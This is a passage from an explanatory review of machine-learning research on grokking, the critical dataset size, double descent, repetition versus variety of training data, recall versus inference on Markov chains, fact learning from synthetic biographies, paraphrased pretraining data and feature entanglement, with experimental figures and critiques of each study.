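Nanda and colleagues studied what changes inside a network when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, and then worked out how the trained network did the addition.

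It turns addition into rotation. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows the idea. To add 9 and 5:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. This gives 270 and 150 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60.
3. Compare the total with the angle of every possible answer by taking the cosine of the difference. The answer 2 sits at 60 degrees, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible.

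The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, still score 0.87, close to the right answer's 1. A second dial that turns 150 degrees per hour widens the gap, because the right answer also scores 1 on that dial but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2, its neighbours 0 and every other answer at most 1.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. For each one, it stored the sine and cosine of each input's angle and combined them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

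The researchers checked this by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had slightly hurt performance.

### The rule forms before the test score moves

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look back through training for early signs of it. They measured the loss with only the key frequencies kept, which shows how well the general circuit works by itself. They also measured the loss on the training examples with the key frequencies removed, which shows how well the network can do by memorization.

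| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the general circuit grew and the network came to rely less on memorization, while both training and test loss stayed flat. The sudden improvement came only when weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. A flat test score can therefore occur both when a network isn't changing and when it has already built most of the right circuit.

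These measures don't let anyone predict grokking in a new network, because the researchers had to know the final circuit before they could define them. Working out that circuit took a lot of manual effort for a one-layer network that learned a single rule.

### Why the network switches

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Even when it gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by raising the logits of the right answers, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay discourages this growth by penalizing the square of the weights' overall size.

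*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that two kinds of circuit compete when a model is trained with weight decay. A memorizing circuit forms quickly, while a general circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with smaller weights. If the memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large, its weight decay penalty is four times as high. Once both circuits exist, training can reduce the penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one, which raises test accuracy.

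A simulation of this logic reproduced grokking. It used two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorizing, and training could change only how strongly each table contributed. Generalization was not delayed when both tables could strengthen equally fast, and test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient than the memorizing one.

The explanation is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because the original million-step run had no weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay decreases. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without some form of regularization, but they trained for only 40,000 epochs. The explanation also doesn't cover why the general circuit forms slowly. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes the length of the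 delay as unresolved.

### A critical amount of data

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A general circuit doesn't need larger weights to handle another example, because its rule already covers it. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. At some size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

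Suppose, for illustration, that the general circuit is as efficient as storing 2,000 examples. With 4,000 examples, the general circuit is more efficient and training will eventually produce it, but with 1,000, storing the examples is more efficient. Repeating those 1,000 examples doesn't change this, because the network has to store each of them only once. No number of extra epochs should therefore help when the dataset is below the critical size.

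Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They first measured efficiency in networks trained on random answers, which could only memorize, and in networks that relied almost entirely on the rotation algorithm. To produce the same logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the rotation networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random starting points, so the critical size is better thought of as a range.

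Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule perfectly and continued training them on only part of the data. The networks kept the rule if the remaining set was large enough, but below a fairly sharp threshold, their test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers call this reversal "ungrokking" and found the same pattern on other arithmetic tasks.

The smaller dataset followed the same rule, and the networks' task had not changed. Removing examples was enough to make memorization the more efficient solution. If language models behave similarly, ending training with many passes over a small collection could weaken general circuits that the larger corpus had supported. This is an inference from one-layer networks, and these studies did not test it on text.

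The strength of weight decay did not change the threshold, as the theory predicts. This is compatible with Power and colleagues' finding that weight decay more than halved the amount of data a network needed, because they stopped training after 100,000 steps. Weight decay can make the switch happen sooner, so that more runs switch before that cutoff, without changing which solution is more efficient.

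Networks trained on close to the critical amount of data can get stuck between memorizing and generalizing. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples and found at least six that ended up generalizing only partially, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they fully learned the rule. Slightly more than the critical amount of data is therefore not much use to a developer with limited compute.

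### Is grokking a kind of double descent?

In Power and colleagues' grokking run, held-out loss rose and then fell again, which is double descent over training time. Two groups have tried to explain grokking and double descent together.

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) attributes both phenomena to patterns that networks learn at different speeds. In this account, a network quickly learns simple heuristics, then overfits, and finally learns a slower pattern that generalizes well and replaces the overfitted one. Double descent occurs when the early heuristics are useful, so test accuracy rises, falls as the network overfits, and rises again. In grokking, the heuristics are nearly useless, and test accuracy stays low until the network learns the slower pattern.

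The paper gives an example of such a heuristic in modular division. The network learns early that zero divided by anything is zero, which covers only one entry in 97, so test accuracy rises slightly long before the main rise. The paper also reports the same sequence as networks get larger. Among networks trained for the same 400,000 steps, test loss first fell with size, then rose sharply, and then fell again.

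Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, build on the competition between circuits. They compare the size of the training set with the number of examples the network can memorize, which rises with the network's size, and with the critical dataset size, which they found falls as the network grows. A network of width 64 learned addition almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

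| Size of the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|
| More than it can memorize | Memorizes some examples, then learns at least part of the rule, which improves both training and test accuracy |
| Small enough to memorize, but above the critical size | Memorizes everything, then switches to the rule (grokking) |
| Small enough to memorize, and close to the critical size | Memorizes everything, then generalizes partly |
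| Small enough to memorize, and below the critical size | Memorizes everything and stops there |

This explains why a larger network can do worse. With 2,600 examples, very small networks generalized a little because they couldn't memorize everything. Networks of width 24 to 40 could memorize everything, and their test accuracy was zero. Wider ones began to generalize again. With 4,000 examples or more, this dip disappeared and accuracy rose with network size. Huang and colleagues correctly predicted that a harder rule would bring the dip back. With 3,000 examples, squaring the sum made a slight dip much deeper.

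Davies and colleagues' account is the more flexible of the two, which is a weakness because one can produce almost any curve by choosing how fast each pattern is learned and how useful it is. Huang and colleagues predict how much data should make double descent appear or vanish. They also found a difference that an account based only on learning speed would miss: a network's weights grew when it generalized because it couldn't memorize everything, but shrank when it grokked. Late generalization can thus have more than one cause, and a late rise in a test score isn't enough to identify which.

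Huang and colleagues' last experiment most resembles training on text, which contains both arbitrary facts and general rules. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random answers, which the network could only memorize. Learning the addition rule then required a network about 1,570 times larger than with addition alone. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size needed, which suggests that memorization interfered with learning the rule.

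Limited network capacity probably doesn't fully explain the result. The number of random examples made little difference to the size required, whereas a shortage of capacity should have worsened as that number grew. The figure of 1,570 is also rough, because the researchers trained each setting only three times and reported the best result.

### Repetition can help without a delay

Repeated examples can also help a network learn a rule that it would otherwise miss, without any long period of memorization. Charton and Kempe, whose work on common divisors showed that repeating a small subset can help, got a more dramatic result with multiplication. They trained transformers to multiply two numbers between 1 and a million and give the result modulo 67. Every network trained on 600 million examples, but the number of different ones varied:

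| Different examples | Average repeats | Average accuracy | Networks that reached 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| No limit | About 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Networks that never saw an example twice learned only to answer zero every time, and extending training to 2 billion examples didn't help. Networks trained on 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfitted. Training worked only between these extremes, and even there most networks failed to master the task.

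Repeating a small random subset was more reliable. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed set of 2.5 million and generated the rest fresh. Each network saw every example in that set about 60 times. Of 26 networks trained this way, 58% reached 99% accuracy. Replacing some fresh examples with repeated ones therefore helped even though fresh examples were not scarce.

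Choosing the repeated examples carefully brought little or no benefit, but they had to be mixed with fresh ones in the same batch. The networks failed to learn when each batch contained only repeated or only fresh examples. Charton and Kempe don't know why repetition works, or how a network comes to treat an example differently because it was trained on the same one hundreds of thousands of examples earlier.

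They distinguish this from grokking for good reasons. Their networks trained on millions of examples instead of hundreds or thousands, and there was no delay between fitting and generalizing. The effect also didn't depend on the choice of optimizer, while grokking is very sensitive to it.

Charton and Kempe suggest that their method may help language models in fine-tuning, where curated datasets contain few natural repeats, but they didn't test this.

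### Why text is a harder case

A language model may not grok in the same way, partly because grokking begins with a network that has fitted its whole training set. Compute-optimal models and most data-constrained ones are trained on more text than they can memorize. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, these models belong in the top row of the table, where a network generalizes because it can't store everything.

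Text also has no single rule to discover. Varma and colleagues point out that predicting text requires many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in learning speed and efficiency. Their explanation of the sudden switch depends on there being two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between. A model learning thousands of patterns could go through many small switches at different times while its average loss fell smoothly.

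If so, each pattern might have its own critical amount of data, rather like the features in Henighan and colleagues' toy network, though this is speculation.

The evidence for grokking is weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a non-standard set-up, and less dramatically than for arithmetic. According to Varma and colleagues, the networks in this set-up started with very large weights, which let them memorize quickly and meant that weight decay had to shrink the weights a lot.

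### A report of grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model was trained for about one pass over its data.

The researchers used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at even intervals during training. In each of four areas (maths, code, common sense and a scientific subject), they tracked the loss on 10,000 passages from the training data. They counted a passage as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed low and close to its final value. They then grouped the passages by when the model had memorized them.

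To measure generalization, Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They grouped the questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, then matched these groups with groups of training passages on similar subjects. In the maths pairs they show, accuracy rose some time after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model learned later. They call this delayed improvement local grokking because it happened at different times for different data.

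They then used edit distance to compare the routes that passages took through the experts. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one list of experts into another. For example, if one passage used experts 3, 1 and 5 in successive layers and another used 3, 7 and 5, the distance would be 1.

Early in training, nearly all passages took the same route through the model. The routes diverged as the model learned, then became more alike again after the loss had levelled off. The early layers changed most, while routes in the last layer became more varied. Across the four areas, the edit distance between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, so accuracy was higher when routes were more alike. Validation loss predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.55.

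Li and colleagues conclude that the model kept learning structure that different passages could share, even after its loss on them had stopped improving. This would be an important result because it describes an internal change that training loss doesn't reflect.

### Does a delay in one pass deserve the name?

This probably hasn't been shown yet, mainly because it is hard to tell whether a passage has been memorized. A model could reach a low, stable loss on a passage either by storing it or by learning how such passages usually go. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can also level off on passages the model hasn't been trained on yet, which it can't have stored. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the training passages with similar text that the model wasn't trained on.

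The grouping may also exaggerate how sudden the rise is. If questions are chosen because the model began to answer them correctly at a certain checkpoint, their accuracy will jump at that checkpoint, whatever the cause. Answering a maths question is also harder than predicting a page about maths, so it's not surprising that the model learned it later.

The evidence from the routes also has problems. The correlations use at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both drift steadily during training will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Similar routes alone aren't a reliable sign of generalization, because routes were also similar at the start, when the model could do almost nothing.

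A second measure, the smoothness of a passage's route from layer to layer, correlated with accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99. But by the paper's formula, higher values mean rougher routes, so these correlations would link rougher routes to higher accuracy, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Perhaps the researchers reversed a sign when they reported the results.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about test scores. In cases of "fake grokking", a transformer's test performance improved late without the expected circuit forming. The paper also found that models used the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and that grokking mainly connected memorized facts to those paths. It concludes that training until a model groks may be necessary when data are sparse, but that with enough examples of facts being combined, training can stop as soon as the model has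 fitted them, and the model will do equally well. The models studied reuse the same parameters across layers, so the results may not apply to ordinary transformers.

### A better test, on grammar

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize Li and colleagues for having no validation split and for fine-tuning the checkpoints, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delays. Muckatira and colleagues' experiment avoids both problems. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

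For each pair, they checked whether the crucial phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text. If the model was learning particular phrases before the general rule, it should first do well on the phrases it had seen.

In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% about 100 to 900 steps earlier on phrases that had appeared than on phrases that hadn't, depending on the kind of grammar and the random starting point. Random splits of the same sizes didn't reproduce the delay. The other two models generally showed the delay too.

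The researchers also subtracted the model's activations for each ungrammatical sentence from those for its grammatical counterpart. They averaged these differences over the phrases that had appeared in training. This average usually became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences among the phrases that hadn't appeared, which is a sign of a shared feature. But for one kind of subject–verb agreement, the separation stayed close to chance, and the differences spread over more directions after generalization. The change was less tidy than in the addition network, which ended up using just five frequencies.

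This is good evidence that models can learn familiar phrases before they apply a grammatical rule more widely, but weaker evidence of grokking. The delays were a few hundred steps in a run of 2,000, far smaller than the thousandfold delay in modular division, and the model hadn't finished fitting its training text when it began to generalize. Muckatira and colleagues seem about right to call it an analogue of grokking.

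Word frequency could also explain part of the delay. A phrase that appears somewhere in 200 million tokens probably consists of more common words than one that doesn't, and models learn common words sooner. Random splits don't control for this difference. The result also may not be typical of grammar in general, because the researchers started with 67 kinds of sentence pairs, could test for a delay in six of them, and kept the five that showed one.

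### What happens with repeated text

Neither of these studies repeated its training text much, so they don't test the original hope. The heavily repeated runs by Zuo and colleagues, some of which improved again after a decline, come closer to testing it. They suggest that the second rise might be a separate phase in which the model learns general patterns, but they leave this question to future work.

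Kim and colleagues' experiments are less encouraging. Their largest model had spare capacity and very strong weight decay, the conditions under which small networks grok, yet it did best after only eight epochs. It might improve again with much more training, but finding out would take a very long run. If fitting the training data took a month and the delay were proportionally as long as in Power and colleagues' most extreme run, the wait would be about 80 years. With strong weight decay, as in the addition network, it might be closer to seven months.

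## How does the variety of examples affect whether a network looks up or infers?

A network trained on data from a few sources tends to recognize the source and recall what it has stored about it. With enough different sources, it tends to infer the pattern from the text it is given instead. Variety also affects how a network stores facts. A network trained repeatedly on a single wording of a fact may recite it perfectly and still fail a simple question about it.

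The evidence about what happens inside the network comes from small models trained on artificial data. On natural text, researchers have mostly measured test scores. None of the experiments compares a data-constrained language model with a compute-optimal one.

### Recalling the odds or estimating them

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the odds of the next state depend only on the current state. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from these chains. They generated each training sequence from one of a set of random ten-state chains, and they varied the number of chains in the set from 4 to 2,048, not the number of passes over a text. The training data kept returning to the same chains but almost never repeated a sequence.

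The model has to predict the next state without knowing which chain produced the sequence. It can recall the stored chains that best fit the sequence and use their transition probabilities. Or it can infer the probabilities by counting how often each state has followed the current one so far in the sequence.

Suppose a model has stored two chains with the states A and B. B follows A 80% of the time in the first chain and 20% of the time in the second, and the chains are otherwise the same. In a new sequence, A has appeared four times, and B has followed it three times.

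- Recall compares how well the chains explain this. The first gives 0.8³ × 0.2 and the second 0.2³ × 0.8, so the first is 16 times as likely. Averaging the two chains' odds with these weights gives B a probability of 76%.
- Inference uses only the counts. Park and colleagues' version starts every count at one, which gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

If the sequence comes from the first chain, recall's prediction is closer to the true 80%. But suppose it comes from an unfamiliar chain in which B follows A 60% of the time. After 100 appearances of A, 60 of them followed by B, the first stored chain is about a trillion times as likely as the second. Recall therefore predicts 80%, while inference predicts 60%. As the text gets longer, recall gives more weight to the first chain, although the sequence didn't come from it.

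### How many chains it takes

When trained on few chains, Park and colleagues' models predicted those chains well and new ones badly. After 839 training steps, this gap had almost disappeared in models trained on more than about 64 chains.

The length of training also mattered. With 64 chains, the model first used only the overall frequency of each state, then learned to count transitions. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly began to switch to recall. Its training loss kept falling, but its predictions for new chains got worse.

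This is roughly the reverse of grokking. In modular arithmetic, a network that has learned the rule already gets every training example right, so it gains nothing by storing the examples. With Markov chains, recall has an advantage on the training data because a model can recognize a familiar chain after a few transitions but needs many more to estimate its transition probabilities. Further training therefore favors recall, provided the network has enough capacity to store the chains.

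Larger models were more likely to use recall. Making the network four times as wide increased 16-fold, to 1,024, the number of chains it needed for inference. When each chain had only two states, which made it much easier to store, even 2,048 chains were not enough for inference.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in very similar models:

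| Different chains | What the network does during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Moves from simple frequencies to recall |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns to infer from transitions, then switches to recall |
| More than about 7,000 | Learns to infer from transitions and continues to do so |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns to infer relative to how quickly it memorizes the chains. The circuit for inference takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorization takes longer when there are more of them. Whichever circuit predicts well first then receives most of the further training. Slowing the inference circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, while speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain raised it tenfold. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting point. Some networks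 learned to infer early, and others still had not done so after 50,000 steps.

The upper threshold appears to reflect how many chains the network can store. Its value was extrapolated from smaller numbers of chains, and a second method gives about 5,000.

### Two circuits for one task

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Inference relied on an induction head that averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence.

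Recall used a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head:

1. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers.
2. Attention in the second layer averages these lists over the whole sequence. The result, called a task vector, identifies the chain.
3. The rest of the second layer combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored odds.

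The researchers tested this account by taking the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it into the network as it processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted using the first chain's probabilities.

However, finding such a circuit in a language model wouldn't prove that the model was recalling something. In a simplified network with a large enough task vector and enough training chains, the same kind of circuit predicted new chains as well as the best possible inference from transitions could.

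The switch to recall can also remove an induction head. One of Park and colleagues' models, trained on 64 chains, had a clear induction-head attention pattern at step 855, but by step 110,133 attention in its second layer was almost uniform again. A similar switch might contribute to the weaker copying in Hernandez and colleagues' language models, though most of their training text was new.

### More variety spreads activity across neurons

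At the level of single neurons, Park and colleagues found messier internal representations in networks trained on more chains. Activity was spread more evenly across neurons, and it took a combination of more of them to reproduce the right odds. In networks trained on few chains, a small number of neurons accounted for most of the activity.

The researchers also looked for stored chains in individual neurons. Each neuron in the last layer makes some next states more likely and others less likely, so it has its own set of probabilities for the next state. They took a chain's probabilities for what follows one of its states and searched for the neuron with the closest match. The table shows the average mismatch, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

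| Chains in training | Mismatch for training chains | Mismatch for new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Four chains have 40 sets of odds in total, so each set can have its own neuron in the 256-neuron layer. Sixty-four chains have 640 sets, which is too many for that. The fully trained model still recalled those chains, but its neurons matched them only slightly better than they matched chains it had never seen. A network can therefore store its sources without keeping each piece in a separate neuron.

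The concentrated activity resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that memorized images strongly activate a few neurons in a diffusion model. Both results suggest that scarce data doesn't always make a network harder to interpret.

Park and colleagues measured how many neurons were active, not how much the features overlapped, so their results don't settle whether scarce data makes features more entangled. They compare the spread-out activity to superposition, but a feature can involve hundreds of neurons and still have a direction at right angles to every other feature's. The high-variety networks also relied on an induction head, which is one of the easier circuits to recognize.

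### One biography, reread 540 times

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied variety in factual text. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each person's biography stated these facts in six sentences, each built from one of about 50 templates.

The models were trained from scratch on everyone's biographies, then fine-tuned on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They were then tested on questions about the other half, who had appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

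With one fixed biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters read the whole set 540 times. It could predict more than 99% of the facts when reading the biographies, but it answered few of the questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes failed too, and no method of fine-tuning fixed the problem. Varying the biographies did:

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
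|---|---|
| One wording in one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41% |
| One wording in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the words. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's activations just before each of the six facts in a biography. They tested whether the probes could predict all six facts at each point.

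In the model trained on fixed biographies, the probe for a person's employer was only about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from the combination of birthday, university and subject. That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name. With five shuffled wordings of each biography, any sentence could come first, so the name was the only cue that was always available. In the model trained on these, the probes predicted all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy before any of the facts had appeared.

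The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name in the fixed biographies, and the model answered 33% of questions about it correctly, far more than for the other facts. A second probe, which read the activations for a name by itself, recovered roughly the same facts that the model could give in answers.

These measurements come from inside severely data-constrained models. The fixed biographies contain about 7.3 million unique tokens, and 540 passes bring the total to 3.9 billion, or 32 per parameter in the smaller model. That model therefore trained on more total tokens than the compute-optimal ratio suggests, but less than 1% as many unique ones. However, the text is artificial, and there was no matching model trained on plentiful data.

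A model can learn to answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording if it sees similar facts about other people in several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about these added people. Accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though their biographies had not changed. The model had evidently learned from the added people to attach this kind of fact to a name. Adding general text from encyclopedias and books did not have this effect.

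Mixing questions into the initial training also helped. When the model was trained on everyone's fixed biographies together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Leaving all question-like text until fine-tuning made the problem much worse.

### A smaller gain on natural text

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a test inspired by the biography experiments. The developers chose encyclopedia pages containing the answers to a factual test and continued training an existing model on different forms of those pages.

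Repeated training on the original pages gave a score of 59.5%. Replacing them with rewrites added 2.3 percentage points, using both added 4.6, and including questions as well added 6.9. Variety helped, but repetition was still useful. The gains were far smaller than in the biography experiments, probably because the existing model had already learned from varied text how to associate facts with names, leaving less for the rewrites to improve.

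The gains also didn't carry over to longer training on a much larger corpus. The developers think each useful fact made up too small a share of the training data, but they report that adding epochs alone didn't solve the problem. After they rewrote about 30% of their factual web documents, the score on another factual test rose by about 3 points in a short run. They measured the model's answers but didn't examine its activations, so the results can't show whether it stored the facts differently.

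The kind of variation also matters. In *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), reformatting documents helped models learn facts from them, while an older method that randomly edits words did harm, probably because the edits changed the facts. Some researchers now use far more versions than Allen-Zhu and Li did. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a study of invented facts, used 200 to 300 short documents about each subject in each language.

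### Do interpretable features need varied data?

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) proposes a more general link between variety and interpretability. It examines a network that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates each level's layout at random.

In one layer, they found features for objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Editing the network to ignore the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and left its other abilities intact, so the network did use this feature. Other layers were much harder to interpret. The game varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. The researchers' diversity hypothesis is that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and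 only if its training data vary enough at that level.

To test it, they trained networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged whether eight features of each network were interpretable, without being shown how many levels it had trained on. The figures below average two networks for each number of levels, and the last column also averages the two researchers' ratings.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
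|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

The trend is strong, but the ratings are subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from the network's behaviour, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis "highly unproven". Networks trained on fewer levels presumably also played each one more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low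 variety from that of repetition.

They tried to add variety at a lower level by retraining the network with randomly generated graphics and by adding noise to the images, but a common method for visualizing features worked no better. They suggest that variety may help only if it matters for the task. If a network can still win by spotting a few small patterns of pixels, it has little need to learn richer visual features.

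Later experiments on other kinds of network give mixed support. The biography experiments fit the hypothesis well, because a simple probe could read a person's facts from the name only when the training text was varied. Park and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with it, because individual neurons held odds that the researchers could match to the training data even though there were only four chains. A stored example can be readable to someone who has the original to compare it with, but the CoinRun researchers were looking for general concepts, which a network that memorizes its levels may not have.

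### Can paraphrases replace new text?

If part of the problem with repeated text is its lack of variety, a developer could have another model rewrite the text between passes. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested this on models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, using a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of web text. A small language model rephrased each document or turned it into another format, such as a question and answer. Yu and Xiong trained this rewriter to write well, stay faithful to the source and produce text that the main model could still learn from. When the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated new versions of the documents.

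The rewrites made the original text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens as plain repetition did. At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, models trained on the rewrites outperformed those trained on the same amount of unique web text.

That doesn't mean paraphrases are better than new text in general. Yu and Xiong measured accuracy on nine question-answering and reasoning tests, and rewriting web pages as questions and answers may itself help on such tests. They also acknowledge that the comparison with unique text isn't equal. Although they rewarded the rewriter for staying close to the source, information from its earlier training could have entered the text.

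Other results suggest that how text is rewritten matters a great deal. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that naive synthetic text can help little or even do harm, while varied rewrites of well-chosen documents help. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), structured teaching formats worked better than simple paraphrases, and increasing the rewriter's size beyond a billion parameters usually added little. Original web text was still needed for common-sense reasoning and variety of language.

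Rewriting can also introduce repetition. Yandex's developers trained a model on generated answers that always gave a person's birth and death dates along with their age. When an example in the prompt contained a birth year, the model answered questions about dead writers' ages with birth years. Rewriting the training answers in more varied styles removed the problem in the cases the developers checked.

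A faithful paraphrase can't add information that the source lacks. It is like another sequence from a familiar Markov chain, rather than a sequence from a new one. Suppose the only page about a rare mineral describes a green sample from one mine. Twenty rewrites of that page might teach a model to connect the colour with the mineral's name instead of with the page's wording. But the model can't learn from them whether the mineral is usually green or only green at that mine. It needs a page about another sample to learn that.

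## Are the features of rarely seen concepts more entangled?

In a small network, a feature that appears rarely in the training data overlaps more with other features, and this entanglement falls as the feature appears more often. Language models show related patterns. Researchers can read and steer a concept more easily in models trained on more text about it, and the facts that models represent most simply tend to be those mentioned most often in their training text.

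These studies measured how common a concept is, which is different from how often a developer repeats the text. None of the evidence comes from comparing data-constrained and compute-optimal language models, so its implications for repeated data are an inference.

### Measuring entanglement

To measure entanglement, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give each feature i a direction v_i of length 1 and find its largest overlap with any other feature:

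E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 0, and a feature that points the same way as another scores 1. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane score 0.5 each. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) averages this score over all features to describe the amount of superposition.

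Because the score uses an absolute value, two features that point in opposite directions also score 1. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks often arranged features in such pairs, and a network that discards negative readings can still read either feature perfectly when the other is absent. A high score therefore means that editing one feature will disturb another, but the network may still easily distinguish them.

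Some entanglement is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. Take 12 features in 4 dimensions. If the directions are evenly spread, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all 12, including itself, add up to 12/4, or 3. The feature's overlap with itself contributes 1, which leaves 2 to share among the other 11. If the shares are equal, each squared overlap is 2/11 and each overlap is about 0.43. An uneven spread only makes the total larger. For N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

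√((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

which is √(8/44) in this case. One feature can score lower than this, but only if others score higher. Twelve features can't quite reach the floor, because a perfectly even arrangement of N directions requires N to be at most M(M + 1)/2, a condition given in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. In four dimensions, that is ten.

### A toy transformer with a neglected source

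Li and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from three Markov chains. Each chain could produce only four sequences, and the researchers counted each one as a feature, making 12 in total. The transformers had four layers and only four dimensions to represent these 12 features.

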